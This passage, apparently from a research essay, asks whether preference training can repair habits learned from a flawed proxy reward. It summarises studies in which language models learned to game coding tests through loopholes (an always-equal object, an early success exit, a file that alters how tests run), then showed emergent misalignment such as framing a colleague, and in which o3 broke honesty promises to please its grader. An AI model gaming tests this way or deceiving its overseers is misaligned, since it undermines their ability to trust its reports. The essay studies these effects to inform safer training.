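This is evidence against the two-stage pipeline, which also continues from the last policy. The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the failure, because its coefficient was only 0.0001. A divergence of 200, about where the first round's policies began to fail badly, adds a penalty of only 0.02. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. By the end of the fourth round, a policy that continued from round to round had trained for 24,000 steps, compared with 6,000 for one restarted at the beginning of that round. Some of the failure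 may therefore come from the length of training, and a proxy stage followed by a long preference stage would carry the same risk.

Walker has better prospects in one respect. Wolf and colleagues' first reward was itself a reward model, and every later reward model started from the same small network, so a new one could repeat an old one's mistakes. The later models also shared data with the earlier ones when they were trained on comparisons from all the rounds. Walker's proxy is wrong because its designer left out footsteps, and there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on the owners' comparisons to make the same mistake.

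Over-optimisation was also severe in these experiments, with the true reward falling below zero at high divergence in the first round. A designer who watches clips and stops training at the first passable gait should do much less damage. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the supervised model.

The damaged policy is still useful when training restarts, because the latest policy generated the responses for the next round of comparisons. The next reward model learned to give that policy's failures low scores, even though the next policy inherited none of its parameters. DeepSeek's researchers also discarded parameters between stages, but they kept selected outputs as examples to imitate. An untrained Walker is a useless starting point, so the designer could save the first passable copy from the proxy stage, begin every preference round from it, and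 use later copies to supply clips of stamping and leaping. However, each restart discards good training along with bad, as Wolf and colleagues also note.

The researchers also tested several ways of reusing information between rounds. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging the scores or the parameters of successive reward models gave no clear gain over using the latest one. The mixture of parameters worked better with a larger reward model (160 million parameters instead of 70 million), possibly because a more accurate reward does less damage. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every option tested.

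The reported run times suggest that the direct experiment is feasible for a small language model, with ROUGE as the proxy. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 9 hours per round. Three groups of 16 runs, with one preference round per run, would take about 420 hours, plus the time for the first stages and the final scoring.

### Whether cheating spreads

A language model might learn more than a single habit from a flawed first reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with openly available models and training tools.

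The first reward in their experiment was hand-written, like Walker's proxy. A model earned up to 4 points when its code passed a set of tests and 1 point for laying out its reasoning correctly. The researchers deliberately left three loopholes. A model could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the program early with a code that signals success, or add a file that changes how the tests run. The models learned about these tricks either from their instructions, which also told them not to use the tricks, or from about 70,000 synthetic documents they trained on beforehand. Some runs accidentally used both sources.

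After reinforcement learning, the researchers ran misalignment tests on the models. An AI judge counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm, deception or power-seeking. The table shows runs in which the models had learned to cheat. For the models that learned from instructions, the researchers listed only the runs with the most extreme misalignment.

| Source of the tricks | Model | Average misalignment, by run | Framing a colleague, by run |
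|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 4.0%, 4.3% | 18%, 18% |
| Instructions | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 6.4% | 27% |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 3, 7 billion | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% |
| Both | Olmo 3, 32 billion | 5.6% | 16% |
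| Both | GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 2.3% | 0% |

The averages are low, and in the Olmo runs much of the average comes from a single test. Results also varied widely between runs. With documents alone, two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of training. Among the models that had learned from documents, the larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned when it had learned to cheat. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because the version that couldn't cheat had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The largest model, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, became significantly less misaligned when it had both sources. The documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement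 learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in theirs.

So a hand-written reward with large loopholes can change behaviour well beyond the task, but it doesn't do so reliably. Golechha and colleagues didn't add a preference stage afterwards, so their results show a kind of damage that one might have to repair, but they don't show whether it could.

One proposed remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the first stage. The training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on the smaller Olmo model. It learned to cheat under all of them, and misalignment on two of the tests was highest with the inoculation prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported clearer results. Golechha and colleagues later suspected that the KL penalty in their experiment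 had reduced emergent misalignment, so the experiment may have been a weak test of the remedy.

Little of this seems likely to apply to Walker, whose network receives only the positions and speeds of its body. A language model has been trained on text about cheating, so it can connect a trick in its code with dishonesty elsewhere. A language model trained on ROUGE falls in between. It could learn to stuff its summaries with words likely to score well, but repeating words from an article resembles cheating much less than disabling a test does.

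In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training the models learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The loopholes were still open, so the reward still encouraged cheating, but a habit that seems to have disappeared may still be easy to bring back. Researchers running the direct experiment could test for carry-over by briefly restoring the proxy after the preference stage and measuring how quickly each group starts stamping. If the stamping group relearns stamping much faster than the neutral group learns it, the preference stage had hidden the habit without fully removing it.

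### Learning to please the grader

A model could also carry over a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), and measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers train two copies of the same model on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's state the reverse. Both copies then get a coding task in which the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking the promise. If the model cares about honesty for its own sake, or about what its developers want, the grader's supposed preference for completed tasks shouldn't make it more likely to break the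 promise.

They applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Saved copy | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
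| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training. Its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In an open model with 120 billion parameters, training that specifically taught cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

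Preference training might not easily remove this strategy, because it is also graded. If people reward honest answers, a model that is honest because its developers want honesty earns the same reward as one that is honest because it expects the grader to approve. When behaviours are equally rewarded, training tends to preserve whichever was more common at the start. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument against the usual remedy of widening the range of training situations, since a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well in all of them.

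They also point out that a model may be reward-seeking in one setting and not in another. It might please users out of simple habit in conversation, but reason about graders when a task resembles its training environments. Comparing only chat responses could then leave its behaviour in coding tasks unchanged. Developers who want a preference stage to correct flaws from rule-based coding rewards should therefore include long coding tasks in the comparisons. This would at least expose ordinary bad habits, even if it couldn't distinguish honest motives from strategic ones.

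The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but the saved copies had no safety training, so the results don't show how much of it would survive a preference stage. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on published copies of Olmo 3 from before and after its rule-based stage, and the effect did not replicate. This may be because Olmo 3 had already trained on preferences before that stage, but its size or the amount of rule-based training may also explain the difference.

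Researchers have started to work out which kinds of training favour such general strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* analyses a toy model and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simple example shows why variety in tasks could matter. Suppose training consists of 20 updates, and each one doubles the odds of whatever strategy earned the reward. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, but it starts out 100,000 times rarer than the habit that suits any particular task. With two kinds of task, each habit gets 10 updates and its odds grow about 1,000-fold. The general strategy gets all 20 and its odds grow about a million-fold, but it is still roughly 100 times rarer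 than either habit. With 10 kinds of task, each habit gets only two updates and its odds grow fourfold, so the general strategy ends up more than twice as common as any one habit.

If this is right, varied preference prompts have a drawback. They help people notice bad habits in more situations, but they also give a model more practice at working out what people will approve of. A narrow proxy stage should produce little reward-seeking, because a habit that suits its one formula is enough to earn reward. Walker can't become a reward-seeker in this sense, because its inputs describe only its body, not who is judging it.

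### How much there is to undo

Most of this evidence comes from policies trained far past the point where Walker's designer would stop. Golechha and colleagues usually tested their models just after cheating had peaked, and the runs that Wolf and colleagues couldn't rescue by mixing parameters were badly over-optimised. In the o3 run, the grader's supposed preference moved the earlier copy's behaviour by 16 points and the later copy's by 78. A defender of the pipeline can reply that if the proxy stage stops before many flaws build up, the preference stage doesn't need to be very good at removing them.

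The softmax update rule gives an idea of how much stopping early could help. Suppose Walker chooses between only its softer gait, with a true reward of 1.7, and its heavy gait, with 1.3. If it uses the softer gait with probability $p$, each update raises the log-odds of that gait by

$$2\,\eta\,p(1-p)\times 0.4.$$

Adding up the updates until Walker uses both gaits equally, with the learning rate $\eta$ set to 0.1, gives these figures:

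| Share of runs with the softer gait at the switch | Updates until it reaches half |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 80 |
| 1% | About 1,350 |
| 0.1% | About 12,700 |

A different learning rate would change all three numbers in proportion. When the softer gait is already rare, making it ten times rarer multiplies the recovery time by nearly ten. The last part of a long proxy stage can therefore account for most of the recovery time, even if Walker's gait looks much the same whether it uses the softer gait 1% or 0.1% of the time. The calculation also assumes exact updates from a correct reward. A real policy learns from a limited number of attempts and might not try the softer gait at all for long periods, so stopping the proxy stage late would delay recovery even more.

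But stopping early can't remove a flaw that appears before the skill does, as the Atari agents that froze their plane showed. The first Walker that can cross a room probably won't leap, but a clumsy robot may stamp from its first steps, and then even the earliest copy that walks passably will stamp too.

Before collecting any comparisons, the designer can check for this by recording 100 runs from the copy that will enter the preference stage and counting the soft ones. If there are none, the softer gait's true share is probably below 3%, and at 3% the calculation above gives about 490 updates. An earlier copy, or one trained on a proxy with a rough penalty for impact, may do better. In the direct experiment, adding a fourth group that leaves the proxy stage early would test the defender's reply. If that group ends up walking as softly as the neutral one while the fully trained group still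 stamps, the length of the proxy stage matters more than the flaw in its formula.
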